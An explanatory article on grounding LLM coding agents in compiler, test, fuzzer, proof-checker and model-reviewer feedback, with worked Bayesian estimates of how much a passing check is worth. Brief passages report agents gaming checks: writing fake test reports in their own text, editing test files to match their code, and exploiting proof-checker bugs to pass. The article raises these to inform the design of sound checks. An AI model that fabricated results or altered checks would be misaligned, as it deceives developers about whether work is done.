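# Grounding LLM agents in test, compiler and tool feedback, and the safety limits of tool use

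## How an agent loop works and what its checks observe

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a passage of text and produces the words likely to follow. On its own it can write a computer program but cannot run one. An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Programmers use such agents to fix faulty code, and most of the actions are ones a programmer would take, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests.

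Compilers and tests are ordinary programs whose output lets an agent check its work against something other than its own judgment. Researchers call this grounding. It makes agents more reliable but also more dependent on their tools, because an agent that corrects its work against a faulty test will tend to reproduce the test's error. Tools also add risk because an agent that can run commands can delete files or send messages, so whoever deploys one has to decide what its commands may do.

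### One job, step by step

The harness is an ordinary program that surrounds the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software layer that supplies a model with tools, memory, permission limits and feedback. The model only produces text. Text that requests a program or service is a tool call. The harness runs the program and returns its output, the tool result, to the model.

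*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call or a final message. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model keeps no memory between exchanges, so everything it needs to know about the task must be in the prompt.

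Suppose a user reports that a sales dashboard crashes for shops that have not sold anything yet. The dashboard relies on a Python function that averages a list of numbers, and the project already has two tests for it:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

def test_ordinary():
    assert average([2, 4]) == 3

def test_empty():
    assert average([]) == 0
```

The model requests the file, reads it and proposes an edit. It guesses that a shop without sales sends no list at all, so it adds a line that returns 0 when `numbers` is `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The harness writes the edit to disk. The model then requests `pytest`, the command that runs the project's tests.

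The test run returns an exit code and a text report. An exit code is a number that a program passes to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. This run's exit code is 1, and the report shows that `test_ordinary` passed and `test_empty` failed with the message `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`. The list exists but is empty, so the function still divides by its length, which is 0. With this message in the prompt, the model writes a second edit that makes the function return 0 for an empty list, and requests the tests again. This time the exit code is 0 and both tests pass. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another tool call.

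In Codex, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whatever the last result was, so the passing tests did not end it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small teaching agent, Ark, whose whole loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark's loop ends when the harness accepts the model's request for an action named `finish`, or when the permitted number of rounds runs out. Ark's standing instructions specify when to run tests, but the model can disregard them. A developer who wants a task to count as done only when the tests pass has to build that condition into the harness.

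### Why the correction has to come from outside

Grounding here means that the agent's next step depends on an observed result and not only on the model's own text. The second edit to `average` was better than the first because a real error had ruled out the first guess. Tool results also reach the model as text, so the model can write a convincing test report without any test having run. To guard against this, Valente instructs the model to stop after naming an action and adds, "Never include Observation."

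Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced that format of thought, action and observation in *ReAct*. They prompted Google's PaLM model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search, and compared it with the same model reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, they labelled a sample of right and wrong answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Yet the version with tools scored slightly lower overall, 27.4% against 29.4%. It made more reasoning errors, some of them because the model kept repeating the same step, and in 23% of its failures the search had returned nothing useful.

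*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. This weakens the case for ReAct's format of interleaving thoughts with actions, but leaves open what the observations contribute.

Code allows a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can switch execution on and off. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 translate 560 C++ functions into Python and revise the translations that failed. Its first attempts were right 77.3% of the time. Revision using test results and the model's own explanation of the code raised that to 90.4%. Revision without running the code reached 78.4% at best.

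Those figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the model saw the same tests that graded it. In another of their experiments, on short Python problems, the model saw only one of three tests. GPT-4's score rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with test results, and to 76.4% when it only reread its code, so rereading alone produced nearly half of the gain.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory to the agent loop. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the harness puts the last few notes into the prompt for the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, this agent solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 in the best earlier result. The agent also wrote its own tests, so its feedback was only partly external. The results came from real execution, but the model had chosen what to run and what to expect.

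Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested self-correction without an outside signal in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4 answered school-level maths problems, reviewed its answers and answered again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop revision as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. They argued that earlier successes, including some of Reflexion's, had depended on this kind of help. In their view, accuracy fell without it because models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

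A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why a second look can do harm. Let A be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

If a model starts at 95% accuracy and revision spoils 2% of its right answers, it loses 1.9 points and must fix 38% of its wrong answers to break even. Stopping once the answer is correct reduces h, the share of right answers spoiled, to zero, so revision can no longer lower accuracy. A test plays roughly the same role for code, since the agent leaves passing code alone and revises failing code. The test determines how well correct code is protected and how much wrong code is left unrevised.

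The 2023 finding has since weakened but still partly holds. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that an unaided second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Results were worst on yes-or-no reading-comprehension questions, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. But the same procedure raised the accuracy of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths, where its low initial accuracy left many errors to correct.

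Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested mostly newer models and found that self-correction helped on average on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the study, gained less than the others on the hardest reasoning questions.

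The title of the 2023 paper therefore no longer holds as a general claim. Models do correct themselves, most reliably when they can work through the check in their own text. Stav and colleagues did not test code writing, and an agent that can run its code seldom has reason to only reread it.

### What the common checks look at

A check is anything that accepts or rejects the agent's work, and the usual checks for code test for different things. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it does not run the program on any input. It would accept all three versions of `average`, because the language allows dividing by a number that might be zero.

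A unit test runs one small piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. `test_empty` is a unit test that checks the function's behaviour on a single list. A regression test, such as `test_ordinary` here, checks that something that used to work still does. Hidden tests are ones the agent never sees, which someone else runs on the finished work. They matter because an agent can write code to suit a test it has read, deliberately or not.

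SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for coding agents, combines these ideas. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading. Each of the 500 tasks comes from a bug report that the maintainers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. The grading program then applies the agent's edit and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the edit broke anything that worked before. In the dashboard example, `test_empty` would be a FAIL_TO_PASS test and `test_ordinary` a PASS_TO_PASS test. The agent doesn't see any of these tests, and its edit counts as a fix only if they all pass.

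The prompt also affects a model's grade. In *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs the benchmark, the research institute Epoch AI explains that it instructs models not to edit the test files. Otherwise, a model might reorganise the code sensibly, change the tests to match, and then fail the original tests, which determine the grade.

### What a single result rests on

When the second test run returned exit code 0, the agent treated the bug as fixed. That conclusion is sound only if the test captures what the user asked for, the tool ran correctly, its report is accurate and the model read the report correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the check can accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false alarm). The larger the share of wrong work a check accepts, the weaker a pass is as evidence that the work is correct.

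The hardest of these to confirm is whether the test matches the user's request. The dashboard's user wanted the crash to stop, and `test_empty` passes only if the code returns 0. But a shop with no sales has no average, so showing 0 may mislead the shop's owner, and the user may be unhappy with code that passes the test.

Professionally written tests have the same problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, although three developers had screened each task before the benchmark was released. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every unexamined task is sound. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5–10%. One task's tests required a function named `get_annotation`,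 which the bug report never mentions. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the request, which is a more dangerous fault because an incomplete repair could pass.

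The tool may also run incorrectly. A test command can load an old installed copy of `average` instead of the file that the agent has just edited, so the test fails however the agent edits the file. OpenAI found a similar problem in the original SWE-bench, where a badly set-up environment could make tests fail regardless of the solution. An agent that assumes such a failure comes from its code starts changing code that is already correct.

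Shortening a command's output can cause a harness to record failed tests as passed. For example, the model might request `pytest | tail -5`, which uses `tail` to keep only the last five lines of output. By default, the shell then returns the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even when every test has failed. The text would still show the failures, but a harness that checked only the exit code would record a pass.

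Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, use "feedback blindness" to mean a model's tendency to repeat its earlier plan as if the tool result had not arrived. Their remedy is a prompt that requires the model to acknowledge the last result before it plans the next action. They argue from control theory and do not measure how often feedback blindness happens, though the repeated steps that Yao and colleagues saw in ReAct look like the same thing.

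Long jobs can outgrow the maximum length of a prompt. Bolin explains that when the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If that version omits the error message from `test_empty`, the agent has to run the test again to recover it.

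## Choosing the check: compiler, tests, proof checker or model reviewer

The tests in the dashboard example ran `average` on two lists. A developer could also have the harness compile the code, scan it for risky patterns, run it on random lists, require a mathematical proof or send the change to another model for review. The choice matters because when an agent revises its work until a check passes, the work improves mainly in what that check measures.

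### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler checks the whole program, including code that no test runs, and takes only seconds on a small program. It reports broken syntax, calls to functions that do not exist and, in many languages, values of the wrong type. Python doesn't detect most of these errors until the program runs, so many Python programmers add a separate type checker. In the dashboard example, a type checker could have shown that the model's first guess was wrong, because `average` never receives `None` if the calling code always passes a list. The type checker would have missed the real bug, though, because an empty list has the same type as a full one.

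Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of compiler feedback alone. They gave 16 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, 699 tasks that had working C solutions in RosettaCode, a public collection of programming exercises. Each model first wrote one program per task without feedback. It then worked in a loop of up to five rounds, in which the harness compiled the program and returned any error message along with the faulty code.

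The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9% and failed only one task. The smaller of two Qwen 3 models went from 18.0% to 97.4%, higher than any model achieved without a compiler. Clear error messages helped most. On the tasks that gained most from the loop, syntax errors fell by 75% and calls to missing functions by 87%. The messages for both identify the line or function at fault. Errors from badly delimited code, which the compiler's messages do not explain, fell by only 36%.

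The programs showed little sign of getting better at their tasks. Across the full set of 699 tasks, the researchers measured how similar each program was to a human solution in wording and meaning, but did not test its behaviour. Similarity barely changed for most models. The researchers also judged three tasks by hand, covering 48 programs written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, incorrect programs (including those that did not compile) fell from 26 to 14, but fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the net gain was in programs that partly worked. Three tasks are a small sample, and the models had five attempts with the compiler but only one without, so the experiment cannot settle how much a compiler helps with behaviour.

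Studies that ran the programs found some benefit from compiler feedback. *HELIOS* (2026) used models to reconstruct source code from compiled programs. Compiler feedback raised the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's reconstructions that worked correctly from 49.2% to 53.2% on one set of problems and from 46.4% to 58.4% on another. *Generative Compilation* (2026) tested newer models and ran the compiler while the model was still writing. On average, 65.9% of programs had compiler errors without feedback, compared with 20.7% with feedback on finished code and 13.1% with feedback during writing. Feedback during writing also gave the most correct behaviour in 11 of 14 comparisons.

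These results are compatible. A program that does not compile fails every test, so fixing compiler errors can be enough to make it pass if its logic is already right. Compiler feedback does not help when the logic is wrong. A compiler or type checker is fast enough to run after every edit, but a clean result is almost no evidence that the task is done.

### Static analysis

A static analyser also reads code without running it. It searches for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a database query built from text a user typed. Most of its rules concern security, which ordinary tests rarely cover.

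In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used such alerts as feedback for three models. In one method, the harness runs the analyser Semgrep after each line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the harness deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. On a set of tasks chosen because they tend to trigger alerts, methods that used an analyser significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge, validated against human labels, confirmed a significant gain in security in only two, so the feedback mostly reduced the number of alerts.

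The models also followed alerts that were wrong for the task. The BaxBench benchmark requires each web server to accept connections from other machines, but Semgrep flags that setting as a risk. Models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. The simulated attacks could no longer reach those servers, so the rate of successful attacks fell even though the code was no safer.

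In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) measured how often static analysers are right. Reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the one weakness each task was designed to provoke, and found it in 39% of them. Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and 48% of its alerts were false. CodeQL, a more elaborate analyser, missed 66%, and 33% of its alerts were false. Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but it agreed with them on only 65% of the individual programs.

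Static analysis suits code that handles passwords, payments or text from strangers, and it adds little overhead. The methods that gave alerts while the model wrote code used 0.9 to 1.9 times as much model output as writing without feedback. A developer should switch off rules that conflict with the task and use a different check to judge whether the code became more secure.

### Tests and fuzzing

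Tests show what a program does when it runs, which compilers and static analysers cannot. Unit tests are quick and point to the faulty part, but they cover only the inputs that someone chose. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) warns that tests a model writes after reading the code may just repeat what the code already does.

An end-to-end test starts the whole program and uses it as a customer would. For the dashboard, it would create a shop with no sales, open the page and read what appears. Suppose `average` now returns 0 and another part of the page divides by that number to work out growth. Both unit tests pass, but the page still crashes, and only the end-to-end test would show it. End-to-end tests take longer, need a realistic copy of the system and sometimes fail because a page loaded slowly, but it is usually worth having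 a few that cover what users do most.

A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs and records any crash, so nobody has to think of each input. It would soon try an empty list on the original `average`. But a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would also accept a version that returned 7 for every list.

To catch wrong answers, a fuzzer needs something to compare them with. It can check how the outputs of different runs should relate; for example, reordering a list should not change its average. It can also compare the outputs of several programs that do the same job. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes researchers who had a model write unusual programs, compiled them with different compilers and looked for results that disagreed. They found previously unknown bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compiler systems. Fuzzing is a good choice for code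 that reads files or messages from outside, where a strange input may be an attack. It mainly takes machine time, often hours of it.

### How proof checkers and program verifiers work

Fuzzing can try millions of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. A program verifier takes code together with a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and tries to prove that the two agree. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification of `average` might look like this:

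```dafny
method Average(numbers: seq<real>) returns (result: real)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures result == Sum(numbers) / (|numbers| as real)
```

The `requires` line restricts the input to lists with at least one number. The `ensures` line specifies what the result must be, using a function `Sum` that the programmer defines separately. Dafny converts the code and these lines into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove them for every permitted list. Dafny also checks each call to `Average` and rejects the program unless it can prove that the list is not empty. The dashboard would therefore fail verification until someone decided what to show for a shop with no sales. Verus verifies Rust programs in a similar way.

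The solver cannot try every possible number of loop iterations, so the programmer or model supplies a statement called an invariant. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, Dafny must prove that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies the promised result when the loop ends. If the invariant is too weak, Dafny rejects the program even when the code is correct. After such a false alarm, an agent may need many rounds of work on the proof.

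Lean is a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. *Lecture 14*, a set of MIT course notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a program that examines every step of a proof and rejects the proof if a step does not follow. This suits language models well because the kernel applies the same check however the model found the proof, even by guesswork.

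In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). Nobody has to read all the lines to trust the result, because Lean's kernel checked the steps and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

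Proof checkers can also find errors that human reviewers missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, in which agents and staff spent 24 days translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The published argument runs to about 15,000 pages, and they had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from it.

### Weak specifications

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Software seldom comes with such a statement, so a person or, increasingly, a model has to write the specification. The verifier checks the code only against that specification, so it can't detect when the specification differs from what the user wanted.

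In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) examined 3,910 Dafny methods that had already passed verification. They call a specification strong if it accepts exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it accepts more than one output for some permitted input. To show that a specification was weak, they looked for a second program that also passed verification but gave a different output. To show that one was strong, they had Dafny prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input must be equal.

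By this standard, 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, were weak. One method should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification required only a non-negative answer. Silva and colleagues replaced the entire program with a line that returns 0, and the new version still passed. For a ladder whose only rung was at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462.

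A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. A route planner, for example, may return any of several equally short routes. But the ladder problem has only one right answer, and the benchmark it came from had labelled its weak specification strong. People made the same error when they labelled the smaller of the two benchmarks. Of the 20 labels found to be wrong, 19 were for weak specifications labelled strong.

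In *VerusEval* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues had five models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that contained the required function. The researchers then checked that each specification was not empty, that it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and that Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. One specification for finding the shortest list in a collection required the answer to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

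The 42.3% figure may be too harsh, because a failed proof of equivalence does not show that two specifications differ. A failed proof was the only evidence against 55% of the results that the checks flagged. The researchers also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious references they reviewed.

Empty specifications, which any program would satisfy, were rare. The emptiness check flagged 104 of the 7,081. *Re:Form* (2025) found the same pattern in 115 failures by a small model writing Dafny, where 60 specifications were too weak and only 4 were trivial. Scanning for empty specifications is easy and worthwhile, but it doesn't catch the main problem, a missing requirement.

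The verifier's acceptance rate is also a poor way to choose a model. In one comparison, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner's programs than for Llama's, but the two models' specifications did not clearly differ in correctness.

The best defence is to settle the specification before the agent starts and stop the agent from changing it. *AxDafny* (2026) did this for 250 programming problems. A model helped draft the specifications, and people reviewed them. A model also compared them with the original problem statements and flagged 14 mismatches, which the researchers corrected. They then ran the verified programs on ordinary tests as a second check. Sample cases can also help check the specification, especially cases with wrong outputs that it should reject. In the Rust study, sample cases showed that 23.6% of the accepted results were faulty. Of the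 results that passed every case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

### What a proof leaves out

Even a good specification covers only the parts of a system that someone applied it to. In early 2026 agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, using about 660 agent sessions over two months (*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, 2026). The main theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any input below a size limit. This would also be true of a program that never compressed anything, so it helps that the new version also passed the existing test suite, as Lean (2026) reports in a presentation of the project.

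*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked this library with fuzzers. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the library's code for opening archive files, which had no proofs. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proofs held up well where they applied, and fuzzing was a good way to search the rest for bugs.

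The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026, two Lean updates fixed bugs that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted. According to the Lean release notes (2026), one of these bugs worked even against the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker did not have that bug, but a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit it along with a different bug in the independent checker. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presented a tiny fake proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. These failures are a reason to keep the checker up to date and to run a second one when an agent might try to pass the check by any means.

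Formal proof makes the most sense for small, stable pieces of code, such as those for compression, encryption or access control, whose purpose is easy to state and whose failure would be expensive. For a dashboard that changes every month, most teams would spend more on writing specifications than the bugs would cost them.

### Review by another model

A model reviewer can consider whether the code does what the user asked, which all the other checks leave open. For example, it might point out that an average of 0 is misleading for a shop with no sales. But it can also approve faulty code because it looks sensible, and a reviewer similar to the model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes.

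*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) tested how well model reviewers could decide whether suspicious behaviour in the machine-learning library PyTorch was a real bug. GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, recognised 90% of the real bugs, but 34% of the cases it confirmed were false alarms. Stricter reviewers raised fewer false alarms but missed more bugs. Reviewing a whole code change is harder, since nobody has picked out the suspicious behaviour in advance.

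A model reviewer's judgment also depends on what it is shown. In the Rust study, Wang and colleagues asked a model to score how well each specification matched its program, from 0 to 1. The specifications that Verus had accepted averaged 0.93, although Verus could prove fewer than half of them equivalent to the reference. When the reviewer compared them with the reference instead, the average fell to 0.78. These scores are not probabilities of being correct, but the drop makes sense because a reviewer that has only the code must guess the intention from it. The reviewer should at least receive the user's original request.

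Model review can also require much more output. In the static-analysis study, 52.5% of the programs DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote without help were both working and secure. Repeatedly criticising and rewriting its own code raised this to 63.5% but took 18.3 times as much output. Semgrep's alerts raised it to 64.4% with 1.7 times as much. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, 39% of GPT-4o's programs still contained the weakness in question, although the model had already reviewed and revised every one.

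A model reviewer is most useful for requirements that no test covers. Its objections are more credible once someone has confirmed them by running the code. For example, if the reviewer says a shop with no sales will see a misleading number, the agent can open the page for such a shop to check.

### Comparing the checks

For most coding work, it makes sense to compile after each edit, run the relevant tests, and save end-to-end tests and model review for a version that might be finished. Static analysis, fuzzing and proof are worth adding where the code is exposed to attack or a failure would be serious.

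| Check | Coverage | False passes | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Syntax, names and types in the whole program | Any error in the logic | Rare, though type checkers reject some working code | Usually seconds |
| Static analyser | Known risky patterns in the whole program | Flaws that match no rule; CodeQL missed 66% of vulnerable programs and Semgrep 46% | Common; 33% of CodeQL's alerts and 48% of Semgrep's | Low |
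| Unit tests | One part of the program, on chosen inputs | Untested inputs and wrong expected results | Tests that demand more than the user asked | Seconds to run, plus the work of writing them |
| End-to-end tests | The whole program, on a few typical uses | Uses that no test covers | Slow pages and faulty test environments | Often minutes, plus a realistic copy of the system |
| Fuzzing | Very many generated inputs | Wrong answers that cause no crash, unless there is something to compare them with | Few for crashes, though some inputs never occur in practice | Often hours of machine time |
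| Verifier or proof checker | Every input that the specification permits | Weak specifications, unproved parts and bugs in the checker | Correct code that still lacks a proof | High; about 660 agent sessions for the compression library |
| Model reviewer | Anything it can read, including the request | Mistakes that look sensible | 34% of the bugs that GPT-4.1 mini confirmed | One model call or many |

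## Calculating how much a passing check is worth

Every check in that table lets some wrong work through, so how far a developer can trust a pass depends on the check and on how often the agent is wrong. The calculation uses three numbers: p, the share of the agent's attempts that are correct; s, the share of correct attempts that pass the check; and f, the false-pass rate, or the share of wrong attempts that pass.

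### The formula

Take an agent that gets 60% of its attempts right and a test suite with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20. Out of 100 attempts, 60 are correct and 57 of those pass. The other 40 are wrong, and 8 of those pass. That makes 65 passes, of which 57, or 88%, are correct. In general, a share ps of all attempts is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes, so

P(correct given pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

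This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Suppose the same agent does harder work and gets only 20% of it right. Out of 100 attempts, 19 correct ones and 16 wrong ones would pass the same tests, so an attempt that passes would have only a 54% chance of being correct.

Written as odds, the formula separates the agent from the check:

odds that passing work is correct = p / (1 − p) × s / f

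Passing the tests in the example multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, whatever the agent. The ratio s / f is therefore useful for comparing checks. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways to check whether an agent had completed a task on a website. Model-written checking programs accepted 3.5% of failed outcomes and 77.8% of successful ones. A model that judged each outcome directly accepted 31.7% and 98.6%. A pass from a program multiplies the odds by about 22, and a pass from the judge by about 3. If an agent is right 60% of the time, a pass from a program raises the probability that its work is correct to 97%, and a pass from the judge raises it to 82%. The programs are stricter, so they also reject more than a fifth of successful outcomes. The comparison covered only 36 tasks, so the exact figures could easily change.

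### Error rates in practice

An f of 0.20 may be too low for tests of real software. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stricter tests are right, 37.8% of that agent's patches were wrong, including 16.6% that the original tests had passed, so f was about 44% (16.6/37.8). A patch from that agent that passed the original tests still had a 79% chance of being right, but only because most of the agent's patches were right.

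A pass is worth less when the agent is weaker. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined 1,854 distinct passing patches that a small model wrote for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if two reviewing models rejected it and a script showed it broke something. By that rule, 26.1% were wrong. For another 37.3%, at least one reviewer did not call the patch correct. A passing patch therefore had between a 37% and a 74% chance of being correct.

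In 55% of the 2,001 tasks that Zhang and colleagues' reviewers judged, at least one test also rejected a reasonable fix, often because it required something that wasn't in the bug report. In one of their training sets, such tests affected 74% of the tasks that the model never solved, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. When an agent keeps failing the same test, the test is worth reading. Checks that agents write themselves can be even stricter. In *Veritas* (2026), all but one of the set-ups compared on 33 command-line tasks produced checks that rejected more than half of the reference solutions.

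### Retrying until something passes

The obvious remedy for a false alarm is another attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the apparent gain from repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of bug reports. One attempt per task solved 15.9% of the tasks. With 250 attempts per task, at least one attempt passed on 56%. Counting all of those tasks as solved assumes that the benchmark's tests are always right.

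Suppose an agent works on a single task and starts afresh after each rejection, so that its attempts are independent. Each attempt has a chance ps of being correct and passing, and a chance (1 − p)f of being wrong and passing. The odds that the first pass is correct are therefore ps to (1 − p)f, however many rejections came before it. Retrying makes a pass more likely, but a pass on the thirtieth attempt is exactly as likely to be correct as one on the first. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the average number of attempts needed to get a pass as 1 / (ps + (1 − p)f), which is 1.5 in the 60% example and 2.9 in the 20% one.

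When tasks vary in difficulty, a pass on a later attempt can be weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose s is still 0.95 and f is still 0.20, and the agent has 2,000 tasks. It is right 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the other half. Most of the easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where nearly two thirds of the answers that pass are wrong.

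| Attempt that passes | Tasks accepted | Of these, correct | Worth of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,150 | 950 | 83% |
| Second | 309 | 176 | 57% |
| Third | 158 | 63 | 40% |
| Fourth or later | 383 | 134 | 35% |

After one attempt, 83% of the accepted answers are correct. After unlimited attempts, every task has an accepted answer, but only 66% of those answers are correct. The retries add 373 correct answers and 477 wrong ones.

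This example assumes that the tests are equally good on every task, which matters when the agent can retry. Suppose instead that four tasks in five have tests that catch every mistake, and the fifth has tests that catch none. The average f is still 0.20. If an agent is right 20% of the time, 54% of its first-attempt passes would again be correct. With unlimited retries, though, 84% of its accepted work would be correct, because retries on the well-tested tasks can end only in a correct pass. A developer can distinguish these cases by measuring f separately for different kinds of task, but not from the average alone.

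### Weak models and the ceiling on retries

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first set out this limit for language models and measured it in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two similar sets of programming problems that each have an extended version with many more tests. They used the original tests to decide which programs to accept and the extended tests to decide which were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

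The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This limits the accuracy a model can reach by retrying. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model can't catch up however many times it retries. Several models could not reach GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

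Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that the false-positive rate rose with a model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found because the two papers define the rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues divided wrong passes by all passes, whereas Iyengar divided them by all wrong attempts, which gives f, so both results can hold. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept all correct programs. With Iyengar's values of f, a program that passes is correct 88% of the time if it comes from the weak model and 95% if it comes from the strong one. The strong model's mistakes probably look more like correct programs, but it makes far fewer of them. Because f depends on both the check and the model,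 a developer who changes the model has to measure it again.

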